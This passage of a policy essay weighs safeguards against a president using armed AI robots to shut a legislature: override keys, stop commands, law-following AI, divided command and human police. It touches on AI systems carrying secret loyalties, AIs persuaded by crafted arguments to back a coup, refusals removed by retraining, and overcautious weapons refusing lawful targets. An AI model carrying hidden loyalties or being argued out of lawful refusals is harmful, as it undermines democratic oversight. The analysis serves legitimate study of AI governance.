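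In 2024 the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, proposed a similar operating licence for AI chips, according to Axios. Holders could stop robots that depended on a data centre by letting its licences lapse, but this would also stop whatever else ran there, perhaps including hospital systems.

Takeover access is the most powerful remedy. The holders order the robots to let the legislature's members in and guard the doors. The president would have a strong reason to gain control of at least three holders in advance, since they would be more useful to him than most of his generals. A foreign enemy who stole the key would control an army inside the country. On the day, the president would send the robots orders of his own, so the designers would need to have decided whose orders the robots follow. If they follow his, the override is useless, but if they follow the holders', the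 holders permanently outrank him. He could also accuse the holders of staging a coup, and a citizen watching robots take up positions around the legislature would find it hard to tell who was right.

For a capital city, an approval requirement combined with a stop command looks best. If a president disguises his order to get past the approval requirement, the holders of the stop command can still halt the robots, and they have the whole evening to see what the robots are doing. Both safeguards would work better against a hasty president than against one who had spent a year preparing. Protection against a hasty president still has some value, since the court that sentenced Yoon remarked on how unsophisticated his plan was.

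### Machines trained to refuse

If robots refused unlawful orders, no outsider would need a key to override them. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) propose that AI agents in government should be legally required to carry out their superiors' wishes only within the law. They define an agent as a system that can do a human expert's work on a computer, which could include operating military drones. Such agents would have legal duties without being legal persons, which Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies as the proposal's central innovation.

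O'Keefe and colleagues argue that fear of prison can keep a soldier from firing on a crowd even if his conscience does not. An AI system has no such fear. Unless its designers build in respect for the law, its main reason to obey is to keep its superior out of trouble. O'Keefe and colleagues call systems without that respect "AI henchmen". A president who controls the prosecutors has little to fear from the law, so his henchmen would have little reason to refuse his illegal orders.

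Older proposals of this kind assumed that programmers would have to translate each law into code. O'Keefe and colleagues point out that AI systems can already read laws and reason about them with some reliability. This gives law-following an advantage over an approval requirement, because the robots might recognise a disguised order. A robot told to secure the government district could work out that it was keeping legislators from a vote. Law-following also doesn't depend on a signal that could be jammed or on a person with approval power who could be arrested.

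The main difficulty is whose reading of the law the robots should follow. O'Keefe and colleagues consider two answers:

- The robot uses its own judgement. It might then reach bizarre legal conclusions and act on them.
- The robot predicts how a court would rule. But many rules that bind the executive never come before a court. The robot would also have to leave out some accurate predictions, such as that the judge will take a bribe or that the president will issue a pardon.

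In the United States the president can also issue interpretations of the law that bind the executive branch. On that Friday evening, the president's attorney general could publish an opinion that closing the legislature is lawful. If the robots have to accept it, training them to follow the law would not protect the legislature. O'Keefe and colleagues leave open whether a law that let robots reject such an opinion would intrude on the president's powers, which is probably the most important question in the proposal where coups are concerned.

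Courts could have too much power over the robots as well. If every robot followed judicial rulings, one district judge might change the behaviour of all of them at once. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest sending such disputes first to a panel of judges chosen at random from around the country. That would help, but a ruling that every robot obeys is effectively an override held by the judges. The robots would also need a way to tell a genuine ruling from a fake, which would again require a signing key.

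Copies of one AI model are also likely to make the same mistake. If each of 200 soldiers independently had a 10% chance of refusing an order, about 20 would refuse, and at least one almost certainly would. If 200 robots ran the same model and it had a 10% chance of refusing, there would be a 90% chance that they all obeyed. The real difference is smaller, because soldiers influence one another. But Forethought warns that military leaders could use AI to write justifications that persuade other AI systems to support a coup. A plotter with a copy of the model could try thousands of arguments in private until one worked.

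In August 2025 more than 40 scholars met in Cambridge to discuss the proposal. *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues, 2026) summarises several objections raised there. Machines that obey every law might enforce rules more strictly than legislators intended. Giving duties to the machines could draw attention away from the companies that make them. In war, an overcautious weapon might refuse to fire at a lawful target and endanger allies relying on it. Few participants disputed, however, that the threat of legal liability would restrain a government's AI agents less than it restrains human employees.

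The objection about war is weaker if the robots refuse only a few domestic acts that are almost never lawful, such as keeping legislators out of their own chamber. But an executive that can retrain the robots can still remove the refusals, just as it could remove an override. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest AI chips that would run only agents that a government or private body has certified as law-following. Such chips could prevent secret retraining, but the certifier would then hold a key and would need to be independent of the executive.

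### Divided command, several suppliers and human units

Forethought's idea of dividing the robots among many officers also needs no outside key. If 40 officers each commanded 50 of the 2,000 robots, the president would have to give his order to people who might refuse. But three loyal officers would give him 150 robots, and 150 soldiers once carried out a coup in Gabon. Smaller groups would make a coup harder, but they would require more officers and slow coordination in battle. The president can also promote officers who agree with him, which he cannot do with the leader of the opposition.

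Forethought also recommends that armies use AI from several independent projects to develop their military systems. This protects against secret loyalties and shared flaws. If one company in four had planted a secret loyalty, the other three companies' robots could resist. But it doesn't protect against a president who openly gives all the robots the same order. Buying from several suppliers can help the executive, as Anthropic found when the Pentagon turned to its competitors. It also gives inspectors more designs to check, and the army may have to accept some weaker AI if one company is far ahead of the others.

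Keeping human soldiers and police for domestic duty has the best historical record, though their refusal to obey sometimes comes far too late. Human Rights Watch (2012) lists leaders who lost power, or failed to seize it, because troops would not fire on their own people, including Slobodan Milošević in Serbia, Hosni Mubarak in Egypt and Zine el-Abidine Ben Ali in Tunisia. It adds that even Syria's president, Bashar al-Assad, had to consider that his troops had a breaking point. His army fought for him for another 12 years before it collapsed in December 2024.

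Human units also have to be strong enough to matter. A few hundred police officers could not protect a legislature against 2,000 armed robots, so the rule would also have to keep the robots out of the city, and somebody would have to verify that. *Why Should We Ban Autonomous Weapons?*, an article in IEEE Spectrum, mentions a proposal for cryptographic proof that an accountable human controls a weapon, which inspectors could use to enforce a ban on autonomous ones. That human would normally be in the chain of command, so the proof would show that somebody could have refused an order, but it would not give an outsider any power to stop the order.

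The disadvantage of keeping humans in these jobs grows as machines improve. O'Keefe and colleagues doubt that governments should simply refuse to use AI agents, partly because foreign competitors may use them. That argument is much stronger for defending a country's borders than for policing its capital, because keeping human police outside the legislature would cost a democracy some money but would be unlikely to make it lose a war.

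### The best case for each side

Supporters of overrides can fairly argue that once an army has replaced its soldiers, nobody outside the chain of command could stop the robots that Friday evening without an override. Even a flawed one would force a president to disable it first, which takes time and leaves traces. Technicians would have to open machines or write a suspicious update, and one of them might talk, though this is less reassuring if AI systems do the technicians' work too. An inspector who found 50 disconnected receivers in March could warn the legislature long before the robots arrived.

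Forethought argues more generally that a safeguard may prevent most attempts to seize power even if a determined plotter could remove it, because many people who would seize power if given the chance would not spend years creating that chance. It also argues that even powerful leaders have reason to accept limits while nobody knows who will be in a position to abuse the machines. A president who expects to be in opposition one day might want the robots to have an override by then.

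Some soldiers may welcome limits too. An article from the Modern War Institute at West Point argues that commanders will not use autonomous systems with confidence unless they can limit what those systems may do. The commander, not a court, would set these limits. But software that checks whether a robot has authority to fire at a target could also check for a second signature, which would make an approval requirement easier to add.

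The best argument against overrides is that they create a risk immediately, while their benefit may never come. Every robot would contain a mechanism for disabling it from the first day, and foreign intelligence services would start looking for ways to use it. An honest government would live with that risk of sabotage for decades, and a coup might never happen. If one did, the plotter would be the person best placed to remove the mechanism beforehand, and would do so.

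An override could also make legislators too comfortable, and they might replace human police sooner because they believed they could always stop the machines. Jonathan Zittrain had the same worry about weapons exports. The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) makes a similar complaint about commercial AI, arguing that a mandatory switch would not fix the problem that worries its supporters and would create new dangers for critical infrastructure. Klaassen and Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, object that lawmakers have not made clear who would use such a switch, what it would shut off or when its use would be justified. An override for an army would need precise answers to these questions, and a legislature would have to write them years before it saw the machines. A commentary from the Institute for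 Law & AI doubts that Congress can regulate government AI in such detail in advance, because building and using it involves many separate choices.

The two sides disagree mainly about whether a country can avoid automating its domestic forces. If a legislature can keep armed robots out of the capital and use human police and soldiers there, the opponents have the better argument, because people can refuse orders without relying on a key that somebody could steal. If military rivalry or tight budgets lead the country to automate those forces anyway, the supporters' case becomes much stronger.
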